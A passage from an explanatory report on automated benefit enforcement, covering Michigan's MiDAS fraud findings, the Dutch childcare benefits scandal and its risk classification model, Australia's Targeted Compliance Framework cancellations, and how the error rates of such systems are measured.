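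The work took longer than that. The agency closed its offices, phone lines and website for a week in November 2026 to move claimants' records and retire the MiWAM accounts (Briscoe, *Michigan unemployment service to be down for a week beginning Monday afternoon*, 2026). The new system, MiUI, opened to claimants on 9 November. State officials say it will automate standard procedures so that staff can give more attention to complex claims (Briscoe, *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, 2026). Claimants now certify their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. Someone in Martin's position, paid every two weeks, will still have to work out how much of each payment belongs to which week.

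## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: automatic selection and total repayment

In the Netherlands, a statistical model selected many of the families whose childcare benefit officials would check. The officials then decided who had to repay, whereas in Michigan software made the finding of fraud. The results could be just as harsh as in Michigan. A parent who had paid slightly too little towards the childcare bill, or whose paperwork lacked a signature, could lose a whole year's benefit.

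Accounts of the scandal often conflate the risk classification model, the investigations that stopped payments to everyone who used a suspect childcare agency, and the all-or-nothing recovery that turned small errors into large debts. Officials were already stopping payments to whole groups of parents and reclaiming entire years of benefit before the model came into use in 2013.

### An advance based on an estimate

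Childcare benefit covers part of what working parents spend on registered childcare. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authority, has paid it since 2005. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

Parents estimate their income for the year, and Toeslagen pays them an advance. After the year ends, it works out what they were entitled to and settles the difference. A parent who earns more than expected, or uses fewer hours of childcare, may owe money even after an honest estimate, so debts are a normal part of the scheme. Van Nispen (2024), the MP who chaired a later inquiry, said that this design had exposed ordinary people to large financial risks.

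The most detailed account of the rules is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), a report by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The committee had questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. It found that childcare benefit had more conditions than other benefits, which made mistakes more likely. The benefit also paid the most to parents with the lowest incomes, so they faced the largest debts if something went wrong.

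Dutch social security laws generally include a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules when the result would be unjust. The Council of State, which advises on draft laws, recommended one for this scheme in 2004, but the cabinet refused. It argued that Toeslagen had so many payments to make that it would have to process them mechanically, and that exceptions would disrupt this. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

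Until 2011 Toeslagen had an inadequate computer system, so it paid benefits first and checked claims afterwards, sometimes as much as five years later. Swindlers took advantage of this. In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. The government responded with tougher checks, which also covered childcare benefit. The finance ministry gave Toeslagen €25 million for these checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by reducing undue payments. The budget therefore depended on finding errors, as Robodebt's savings forecast did. Toeslagen's managers worked towards the savings target until 2019.

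### What the model scored

Toeslagen used the risk classification model from April 2013 to November 2019, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament. The model scored rent benefit and childcare benefit separately.

Once a month, Toeslagen's main computer system prepared draft decisions on new applications and on changes to existing ones. The model gave each draft a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked the highest-scoring drafts by hand, with the number depending on how many staff were available. The system processed the rest automatically.

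To train the model, staff gave it thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. The model then identified features that were more common among the incorrect ones. For example, if parents who lived more than 10 kilometres from their childcare address made more mistakes, the model could set a threshold at 10 kilometres and raise the score of anyone beyond it. Features that better separated correct from incorrect applications had more weight. Paying only a small share of the childcare bill often added a lot to the score.

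The model, which both the ministry and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens call "self-learning", changed only when staff retrained it, which they did from time to time. Each round of retraining produced a scorecard, a list of indicators with points for each. The regulator obtained eight scorecards, dated from March 2016 to April 2019.

The model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, so it predicted errors and could not distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. Later training examples also included applications the model had selected. This can reinforce a bias, because officials find more mistakes among the people they check most. Toeslagen added some randomly chosen applications, which would have helped, but the ministry's letter doesn't give their proportion.

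When the model selected an application, Toeslagen held back the payment. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their money. Parents who already received the benefit kept receiving their existing amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. An official compared the application with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. If the parent did not send them, or Toeslagen lost them or failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly reduce the benefit.

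The officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. One advantage was that they could not simply defer to a number, but they also could not go straight to the doubtful detail or tell the parent what it was. In 2021 Toeslagen tested a different selection method on 500 rent benefit applications and told both the official and the applicant why the application stood out.

The ministry says the model was meant to protect parents from large debts. This is plausible, because parents owe much less if a wrong income estimate is corrected in March than after a full year of overpayments. But under the rules Toeslagen applied, an official who found a small error could end the entire benefit, so an early check could itself create a large debt.

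### Stopping payments to a whole group

In the summer of 2013 the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. Its childcare investigations focused on childcare centres and agencies that arrange childminders. Tips could come from the police or the municipal health service, and could concern false timesheets, too many children with one childminder, or several people's accounts used from the same internet address.

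If a childcare agency came under suspicion, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of every parent who used it, sometimes mid-year, before examining any parent's case. It then demanded extensive paperwork from each of them. This shifted the burden of proof to all of these parents, including those who had never met the people under suspicion.

Officials called this the "80/20" approach, assuming that about 80% of the parents had done something wrong and 20% had not. The Tweede Kamer committee found no figures to support this assumption. Even if it was right, stopping payments to 500 parents would hurt 100 who had done nothing wrong. In 2015 senior tax officials made a note to tell politicians about this "dilemma". The note stayed on their to-do list for a long time and then disappeared, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had acted on it.

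In the best-known case, CAF 11, Toeslagen continued to treat the parents as suspects after investigators and prosecutors had concluded that the parents' childcare agency had not committed fraud. The national ombudsman's 2017 report on the case covered 232 families. The head of the tax authority later testified that he had accepted the group approach on condition that parents could get wrong decisions corrected. They rarely could, because the letters were unclear, objections took far too long, and the officials who handled objections were not independent of those who had made the decisions. When ADR, the government's internal auditors, looked for similar cases, their criteria included stopping payments before any investigation of the parent and failing to make clear which documents were missing.

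The social affairs ministry similarly used parents to put pressure on childminder agencies. In late 2013, it began a project to drive out bad agencies, partly by stopping the benefits of parents with faulty paperwork so that the agencies would lose their income. The proposal called these people "fraudulent parents", although faulty paperwork was weak evidence of fraud if, as the proposal also stated, something was wrong with the contracts or timesheets of most agencies and parents.

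The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in July 2020 that, according to the tax authority, the risk model was not used to choose which agencies CAF investigated, but investigators sometimes looked up the scores of an agency's customers. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) nevertheless told parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigators had not used the model. It corrected this four months later in its *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), which said that Toeslagen had also used the scores in other inquiries, including some into terrorist financing.

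### Nationality in the model and in fraud investigations

One of the model's several dozen indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the applicant's score, but could not get anyone selected by itself. Toeslagen had included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because its staff found that foreign nationals made more mistakes when applying. The tax authority says it used the indicator from 2013, and the surviving documents confirm its use from March 2016. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors.

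The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality can affect a person's right to the benefit, because foreign nationals must live in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But the yes-or-no indicator treated a Swede registered with a Dutch municipality, who could qualify, the same as someone with no right to live there. Toeslagen could have combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit, which would have predicted entitlement better and singled out fewer people for being foreign.

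The scorecards show that the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, whatever other nationality they had. This contradicts Bouwmeester's claim that the model treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. The confusion is understandable, since Toeslagen kept and used data on second nationalities elsewhere. In May 2018 its main system still held records of 1.4 million people with two nationalities, and its fraud investigators routinely requested both nationalities.

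Those investigators could request data on every recent applicant of a given nationality. In January 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions for gifts among 120 to 150 people, Toeslagen asked for data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit. The results included 6,047 childcare benefit applicants. Investigators found no clear link between nationality and misuse. A month later, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, Toeslagen requested data on all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the previous seven months.

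The regulator found three unlawful practices: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the model, and using nationality to look for organised fraud. It also judged the last two discriminatory. It did not find enough evidence of discrimination by race or ethnic origin, a finding that would have required proof that Toeslagen intended such a distinction or could have foreseen it. In 2021 it decided to fine the finance minister over the nationality indicator.

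Removing nationality from the model would still have left an indirect indicator of it. In 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën disclosed that the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number to estimate how long they had been in the country. The ministry analysed about 79,000 people whom officials had checked by hand between 2014 and 2019 after the model selected them, and found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented.

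Some of this imbalance would have occurred without any bias. People on low incomes receive the largest benefits, so more money is at stake if they make a mistake. But the ministry admitted it could not rule out bias. A fair test would compare the error rates of these groups in the randomly chosen applications, which the model played no part in selecting.

### A small shortfall and a whole year's benefit

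Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €11,000, and the parents pay only €800 of the €1,000 they owe. These amounts are invented, and the proportional calculation is simplified.

| Method | Calculation | The family must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the missing contribution | €1,000 − €800 | €200 |
| Reduce the benefit in proportion | €11,000 − (€11,000 × 11,800 ÷ 12,000) | €183.33 |
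| All-or-nothing recovery | Set the whole year's benefit at zero | €11,000 |

Under all-or-nothing recovery, the family owes 60 times as much as it would under proportional recovery. It would usually have already paid the €11,000 to the childcare agency, so it would have to find the money elsewhere.

Requiring parents to contribute made sense. Some agencies advertised "free childcare", and a parent who pays nothing has less reason to notice if the agency bills for hours it never provided. But the law was inconsistent even on this point, because the Council of State's rulings allowed childminders to give the contribution back to parents as a gift. A family that paid €1,000 and got it all back could therefore keep its benefit, while a family that paid €800 and got nothing back could lose all of it.

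The law did not clearly require total repayment. In 2009 Toeslagen asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit of parents who had paid no contribution. The lawyer advised that it could reduce the benefit after assessing each case individually, and saw room for a proportional calculation, but considered the stricter reading arguable. Toeslagen chose the stricter reading and won in court. The Council of State, also the highest court for such disputes, did not reject this reading, and Toeslagen then applied the same approach to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

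According to the Tweede Kamer report, these rulings made the practice harder to stop. In late 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted one group of parents to repay only the contribution they had failed to pay. After the Council of State upheld full repayment that December, his officials told him that the law left no other option, although Toeslagen itself had asked the courts to accept this strict reading. In 2014 tax officials revived the idea of collecting only the missing contribution, but the social affairs ministry did not want to change the law. Weekers's successor offered to raise the matter with the social affairs minister but forgot. The government introduced proportional calculation in December 2019, after the Council of State had changed course.

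### The label that ruled out a payment plan

Parents who could not afford a repayment could normally ask for a plan based on their means. After two years Toeslagen stopped collecting the rest, but for another three years it could deduct it from benefits and tax refunds. In the example, a family that could spare €50 a month would repay €1,200 of the €11,000 over those two years.

Toeslagen refused such a plan if it thought "intent or gross negligence" had caused the debt. The parents then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €458.33 a month in the example. That is more than a quarter of the income of a family earning €20,000 a year. If the parents missed payments, the tax authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home. They could also lose access to debt counselling, and other agencies might treat them as deliberate fraudsters.

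Toeslagen often applied the label with little investigation, even though it sounds like a finding about a person's state of mind. In many cases no second official reviewed the decision. A common reason for the label was that a parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended. Toeslagen also used a debt threshold, so parents with large debts were more likely to get the label, and all-or-nothing recovery produced large debts. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests for payment plans. The committee could not establish whether Toeslagen had adopted the proposal. If it did, a fixed rule replaced any inquiry into intent, much as in MiDAS.

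Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample of these labels and judged 94% of them unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly or explain them to the parents, so some of the parents may have been careless or dishonest.

### What repayment did to families

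Debts could be far larger than in the example, because a single missing document could cost a family several years of benefit. In the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*, Van Nispen refers to letters demanding €125,000 within a short period. Spread over 24 months, that would be more than €5,200 a month.

Officials told their minister in 2018 that people with the label might have to live for many years on no more than a welfare income. Toeslagen also deducted old debts from current childcare benefit, which could leave parents unable to pay for the childcare they needed in order to work. After the ombudsman asked about this, Toeslagen began telling parents that the deductions could stop. In questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer, members of the Socialist Party, an opposition party, described families who had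 lost their homes, had their furniture and cars seized, and fallen further into debt after years of deductions from their wages. They were summarising what families had told the party and gave no numbers.

The published totals are poor measures of the harm. Officials checked 79,000 people selected by the model, but this total includes rent benefit applicants, and many of those checked may have suffered only a delay. Bouwmeester's estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as frauds does not show how much each person lost. The number of labels leaves out parents who had to repay a whole year's benefit but were allowed a payment plan. Many people belong to more than one group, so adding the totals would count them more than once.

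### How much of this was automated

European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by computer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens held that the restriction did not apply to applications the model selected, because a person then reviewed them.

Toeslagen made ordinary decisions to grant, pay and reclaim benefits without human involvement, and the regulator accepted this. Those decisions depended on facts about the individual applicant, and people could object to them. The worst treatment occurred where officials were involved, and human review could not protect parents from a disproportionate rule that the reviewers were applying.

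Officials can also skip individual judgement without software, as they did in group investigations. An official who stops 200 parents' payments because they all use the same agency has not judged any of them individually. The effect resembles bulk approval of garnishee orders in New South Wales, except that the Dutch officials had no list of individual criteria to confirm.

### Blaming the algorithm or the law

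Bouwmeester puts the algorithm at the centre of the anti-fraud policy, although he also blames parliament and the courts. Amnesty International called its 2021 report on the scandal "Xenophobic Machines". There is good evidence that the algorithm mattered. It used nationality unlawfully and selected disproportionate numbers of poor and foreign applicants for strict checks, and its scores reached fraud investigators.

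The evidence that law and policy were to blame is stronger for the size of the debts. Toeslagen had adopted all-or-nothing recovery years before it had the model, and no risk score determined how much a parent had to repay. The rule would still have ruined families, though different ones, if Toeslagen had chosen applications at random, whereas most people with small errors would have faced a delay and a modest bill if it had kept the model but reduced benefits in proportion.

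The model therefore helps to explain who suffered, but they suffered so much because of the law and how officials applied it. It is less clear how many victims officials found through the model rather than through a group investigation or an ordinary check. In April 2022 the Ministerie van Financiën was still planning to compare the people the model had selected with those who had applied for compensation.

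The 2020 parliamentary report says much more about law and policy than about the algorithm, but this doesn't settle the argument over the algorithm's role, because the report's terms of reference covered what ministers and senior officials knew and did, and left out risk profiles and blacklists. Within those limits, it blamed all three branches of government. Parliament and the cabinet had made a law without enough room for individual circumstances, Toeslagen had treated mistakes as fraud, and the administrative courts had upheld the result for years. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, his speech as the committee's chair, Van Dam (2020) said that ministers and senior officials had had several chances to prevent, reduce or repair the harm. The cabinet resigned a month later.

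A second inquiry, by the House of Representatives, examined why the scandal had happened. Its remit included discriminatory risk profiles and data sharing, but its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("blind to people and the law"), put bad legislation first among its conclusions. The report also found that the government's use of data had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that sharing unsupported risk scores had worsened the harm. It criticised spending rules that rewarded agencies for finding fraud "even where none existed", and said that MPs and journalists had helped drive demand for tougher policies.

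The committee warned that the same thing could happen again and recommended abolishing the benefits system. The government had already spent three years developing a less drastic alternative for childcare, called direct financing, under which it would pay childcare providers instead of parents. It dropped the plan in April 2018, while Toeslagen was still reclaiming whole years of benefit.

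## Automatic suspension and cancellation of unemployment payments in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since July 2018, withholds unemployed people's upcoming payments, often because they missed an appointment or did not apply for enough jobs. It differs from Robodebt, which claimed back money that people had already received.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs the framework. It pays private companies, known as providers, to help people find work and check that they complete their compulsory tasks. Services Australia pays the benefits. More than two-thirds of job seekers deal with a provider, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, and most of the others manage their tasks online.

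### From a missed appointment to a lost payment

The provider sets out the tasks in a job plan. If someone misses one, the provider decides whether they had a valid reason, such as illness, domestic violence or a lack of safe housing. Penalties then build up in stages:

1. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task has five business days to give a valid reason or meet a "reconnection requirement", a step the provider sets to bring them back into contact.
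2. If they do neither, their payment stops until they do.
3. A failure without a valid reason earns a demerit point and moves the person into the Warning Zone.
4. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks suit their circumstances.
5. After five demerits in six months, a Services Australia official makes a second check. Anyone the official considers unable to do the tasks returns to the Green Zone with no demerits. Everyone else enters the Penalty Zone.
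6. In the Penalty Zone, a recorded failure stops the payment immediately. An official then investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse.
7. Without one, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third leads to cancellation, which means four weeks without payment and a new application.

A person leaves the Warning Zone after six months without a failure and the Penalty Zone after three. After a cancellation, the person returns to the start of the Penalty Zone.

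The usual unemployment payment was between 715.10 and 836.50 Australian dollars a fortnight in August 2025, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman published the first of two reports on the framework. A four-week cancellation therefore cost a recipient between $1,430.20 and $1,673. Someone who received all three penalties would lose seven weeks' payment, or at least $2,502.85. One estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight, so people on the usual payment had little chance to save enough to cover such a loss.

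A person with no demerits can also lose their payment if they refuse suitable work, lose a job through their own behaviour, or fail to reconnect within four weeks of being told to.

| Step | Who or what carries it out |
|---|---|
| Setting tasks and judging the reason for a failure | Provider |
| Comparing the failure with exemptions and income on file | Services Australia's software |
| Suspending the payment in the Penalty Zone | Software, once the provider records a failure |
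| Checking whether the person can do the tasks | Provider after three demerits, official after five |
| Deciding whether there was a reasonable excuse in the Penalty Zone | Services Australia official |
| Cancelling the payment after a third Penalty Zone failure, until July 2024 | Software, once the official recorded the failure |

The software's check of exemptions and income is a useful safeguard because it rejects a failure that conflicts with the person's record. Services Australia says it reverses a suspension if someone later adds an exemption covering the date. But the check can't account for a hospital stay that nobody has recorded.

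### Why losing a payment differs from owing a debt

When an unemployment payment stops, the person has to find evidence and argue their case without the money they need for rent and food. If the agency is slow to respond, they fall further behind, while the agency loses nothing by waiting. Someone who disputes a debt usually still has their income, and although the agency may later take a tax refund or deduct instalments from their benefits, they have time to object first.

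The sums are usually smaller than the debts in Michigan or the Netherlands. A suspension may last only a few days, and someone who reconnects promptly may lose no money. Fewer than 1% of the people suspended in 2023–24 went on to receive a financial penalty, which fits DEWR's stated aim of penalising only those who persistently fail to meet their obligations. But even when the benefit is restored, a short delay can make someone miss a rent payment.

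The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, considered immediate suspension in the Penalty Zone unfair. Officials who spoke to the job seekers rejected more than a quarter of the Penalty Zone failures they investigated, but the payments had already stopped by then. In a second report in December 2025, he recommended that the agencies review this process and ideally give people in the Penalty Zone the same five days as everyone else. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

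### How changing one word made cancellations unlawful

Until April 2022, the law required Services Australia to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then made these penalties discretionary by changing "must" to "may". After the change, an official who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, a job seeker missed a morning appointment but came in later the same day.

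The agencies did not change the software, so it kept cancelling payments without anyone making that second decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 unlawful cancellations between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024, affecting 964 people. Another 45 people had their payments automatically cancelled under a different rule after DEWR had decided to pause cancellations.

First Nations people made up 46% of the 964, but on average 16% of those using the provider service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness. The software applied the same rule to everyone who reached this stage, so the over-representation of First Nations people probably arose earlier, when providers set tasks and recorded failures.

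Some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if officials had followed the law, because an official could have considered all their circumstances and still decided to cancel. It is hard to know how many, since nobody considered the question at the time. The ombudsman said this possibility did not make the cancellations lawful.

DEWR had meant the amendment to support existing practice, such as restoring a payment quickly when an official accepted a late excuse. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the software worked. The lawyers had not designed the new wording for automated decisions, and they assumed that the policy staff understood it. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said that a meeting was "critically important". DEWR replied that policies and processes would stay the same, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record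 of further concerns. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials had received legal warnings and disregarded them.

DEWR also missed the problem in routine checks because it tested its software against its own business rules, which did not reflect the new law. External lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped these cancellations that July without announcing it. It mentioned the pause in a November data release, and its secretary explained it to a Senate committee in February 2025.

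Anderson was unsure whether DEWR should have acted as soon as the lawyers raised the issue, but found that by March 2024 it knew enough to act. By waiting, DEWR left job seekers to bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful.

### Five software errors and an unstable system

In the 964 cases, the software worked as DEWR intended, but DEWR had misunderstood the law. The software also had errors that made it depart from DEWR's own rules:

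| Error | Effect | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Kept people in the Penalty Zone too long | 1,165 |
| Third, caused by fixing the first two | Kept people in the Penalty Zone after the removal of a demerit | 73, who received 99 wrong penalties |
| Fourth | Moved people into the Penalty Zone before Services Australia had finished assessing them | 88 |
| Fifth | Gave people two days too few to reconnect before cancellation | Still under investigation in November 2024 |

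DEWR's IT staff found the first error in April 2020, but the department did not release a fix until August or September 2023. Meanwhile, anyone wrongly kept in the Penalty Zone could have their payment stopped without notice for missing one more appointment.

DEWR then commissioned a review from the consulting firm Deloitte, which DEWR says ran from December 2024 to June 2025. Deloitte found that the system had become increasingly unstable, making flawed decisions more likely, and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. It could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. InnovationAus.com reported in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the technology was still malfunctioning after DEWR said it had fixed the known bugs.

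### What stopped and what continued

DEWR paused the penalties one at a time as it found more problems. In March 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare organisation, said the latest failures affected more than 10,000 people, over ten times as many as previously known.

| Decision | Paused from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation after a third Penalty Zone failure | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
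| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 24 September 2024 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for losing a job through one's own behaviour | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Loss of one or two weeks' payment in the Penalty Zone | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Suspension for refusing suitable work | After mid-2025 | Resumed 26 October 2026 |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | After mid-2025 | Paused |
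| Suspension for missing other tasks | Never | In force |

Most job seekers would have noticed little change, because ordinary suspensions continued. In *Damning Ombudsman report shows government must stop Centrelink payment suspensions*, the Antipoverty Centre counted nearly 350,000 in the first quarter of 2025 (misprinted as "350,00"), compared with an average of about 343,000 a quarter in 2023–24. People could also still receive warnings about penalties that DEWR had paused. The ombudsman saw a February 2025 letter in which Services Australia told a job seeker that their next failure might lead to cancellation, seven months after those cancellations had stopped.

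Cancellations for not reconnecting are far more common than the unlawful cancellations in the ombudsman's main finding. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports more than 80,000 in one year before the pause in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*. The 985 unlawful cancellations occurred over 27 months, or about 440 a year. Some of the 80,000 may have been for people who had found work and no longer needed the payment, so the total does not show how many people lost money they relied on.

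Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. This is the group's own analysis, not a finding by the ombudsman, who did acknowledge concerns about the reconnection rule. The estimate equals almost four years of cancellations at 80,000 a year, so the group may be counting most cancellations under that rule as unlawful. The fifth software error shortened the deadline under the same rule. Someone whose payments were cancelled two days early might have reconnected in those two days, or might never have reconnected.

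### The return of cancellations

DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that the repairs needed more time because of the "greater complexity" of making these parts of the framework lawful, Shepparton News reported. On 4 August 2026, Duggan announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that two powers would return on 26 October if testing succeeded. These were the powers to suspend payments to people who refused suitable work and to cancel payments to people who did not reconnect within four weeks. Both powers returned on 26 October.

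Together, the two powers allow a single refusal to lead to cancellation. Someone who turns down a suitable job and does not get back in touch in time may have their payment suspended. If they then fail to reconnect or give a valid reason within four weeks of being notified, the payment may be cancelled.

Duggan argues for resuming on the grounds that DEWR has a duty to operate the system Parliament enacted and that the framework helps connect people with jobs. The first point answers the charge that DEWR is acting without authority, but Duggan gives no figures on whether stopping payments helps anyone find work. The safeguards for the October restart included software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and testing. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* adds training for providers, plus a fact sheet and diagrams for job seekers.

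The government has also promised human involvement in key decisions, and discretion where the law requires it. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) announced funding for these safeguards. In Duggan's statement, however, this promise covers the penalties still on hold, which he expects to resume in the first quarter of 2027. The Antipoverty Centre objects in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that cancellations, which have already resumed, can happen without human oversight. Duggan does not mention giving people in the Penalty Zone five days' notice when he lists progress on the ombudsman's recommendations.

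Five welfare, legal and disability groups that sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework opposed the restart. They said that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent unlawful decisions, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on its phone line for help with unfair penalties. The groups want the whole framework abolished, including suspensions. ACOSS's chief executive, Cassandra Goldie, said that cancellations bring "no benefit" to people's search for work, but gave no figures.

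The Greens, a party in the federal parliament, objected in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back* (2026). “Punishment without trial” describes an immediate suspension in the Penalty Zone well, because the investigation comes afterwards. It fits the resumed cancellations less well, because people have four weeks to respond, provided they receive the notice.

When cancellations resumed, the secretary of DEWR had still not issued the Digital Protections Framework that Parliament required in 2022. The framework was to set binding rules on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy in the technology used for employment services. DEWR worked on a draft in 2022 and 2023, then delayed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would match government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the secretary could have issued the rules and revised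 them later. DEWR held a public consultation on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in late October.

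## How often the accusations were wrong

Michigan reversed 93% of the automated fraud findings in its first review, the best-known error rate for any of these systems. England's motorway cameras were wrong in about 0.04% of activations. Both figures are shares of accusations, but the reviewers chose their cases and defined "wrong" differently.

### Two error rates from the same system

The same system can have a low error rate and a high one, depending on what the errors are divided by:

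false positive rate = false accusations ÷ innocent people checked
false accusation share = false accusations ÷ all accusations

Suppose a benefits agency checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% are cheating. Its software flags 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest claimants.

| | Cheats | Honest claimants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Accused | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
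| Not accused | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |

The software wrongly accuses 9,800 of the 98,000 honest people, a false positive rate of 10%. Those 9,800 make up about 84% of the 11,600 people accused, which is the false accusation share. The agency could truthfully say that its software correctly classified 90% of cheats and 90% of honest people, even though most of the people it accused were honest.

This happens because honest claimants greatly outnumber cheats. If 20% of claimants cheated, the same software would make 18,000 true accusations and 8,000 false ones, so only 31% of its accusations would be wrong. If 2% cheated, the agency would have to cut the false positive rate from 10% to about 0.2% for 90% of its accusations to be right.

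An agency that extends its checks to people it has less reason to suspect should expect a larger share of its accusations to be wrong, even if the software judges each person just as accurately. Robodebt's expansion from about 20,000 cases a year to hundreds of thousands would probably have raised the share of false accusations even if the debt calculations had been sound.

Reviewers usually recheck only the cases of people the software accused. Nearly all the published figures are therefore closer to the share of accusations that were wrong than to the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people who were accused.

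### Wrong in fact, on intent or in law

An accusation can be wrong because the facts are wrong, because the person did not intend to deceive anyone, or because the law did not allow the agency to reach its conclusion the way it did.

Appeal rulings in Michigan show that some fraud accusations rested on clear errors of fact. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, describes rulings and internal records suggesting that MiDAS had lost or could not read some of the agency's data. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS came online. The system still accused him of fraud, and an agency representative conceded at the hearing that he had not committed any. Nathan Gazza had faxed a form to the agency, but the fax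 went into a filing system that MiDAS could not read.

Gregory Saltzman, by contrast, had received benefits he was not entitled to, because he had not registered for work, but he had not committed fraud. The agency had overlooked the missing registration and kept paying him, then accused him of fraud. The judge called the agency's evidence of fraud "laughable, were it not such a serious matter", since failing to register could not have helped Saltzman get benefits.

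A debt can also be unlawful even when the person owes money. Under Robodebt, averaging would have given the correct debt for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and reported nothing. But the government had no lawful basis for demanding the money unless it had evidence that the person's pay was steady.

A debt can be unlawful even when the person owes some money, so the number of unlawful debts does not show how many people owed nothing. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a separate set of Australian benefit debts that the department conceded were unlawful. They were worth A$4.31 billion and affected almost three million people. A court approved a revised method for recalculating them. The government reduced the Robodebt debts to zero, but some people in this case may still owe money after the recalculation.

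### Michigan's percentages

Michigan reviewed its unemployment fraud findings in stages. In November 2016, the state's unemployment agency and the U.S. Department of Labor finished re-examining 22,427 of them, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 were reversed.

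The agency then reviewed the rest. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) reports the final results, which covered 62,784 findings that the people accused had not appealed. The computer had resolved 40,195 of these and passed the other 22,589 to an investigator.

| Published figure | Findings reversed or upheld | Findings examined | Who decided | Date |
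|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% reversed | 20,965 | 22,427 automated findings | The agency, with the U.S. Department of Labor | November 2016 |
| 47.5% reversed | 6,872 | 14,454 findings with staff involvement | The agency, partway through its review | May 2017 |
| 85% reversed | About 34,200 | 40,195 automated findings | The agency | August 2017 |
| 44% reversed | About 9,900 | 22,589 findings with staff involvement | The agency | August 2017 |
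| 70% reversed | 43,928 | All 62,784 unappealed findings | The agency | August 2017 |
| 8% upheld | Not given | Fraud findings that people appealed | Judges, as counted by the state auditor | February 2016 |

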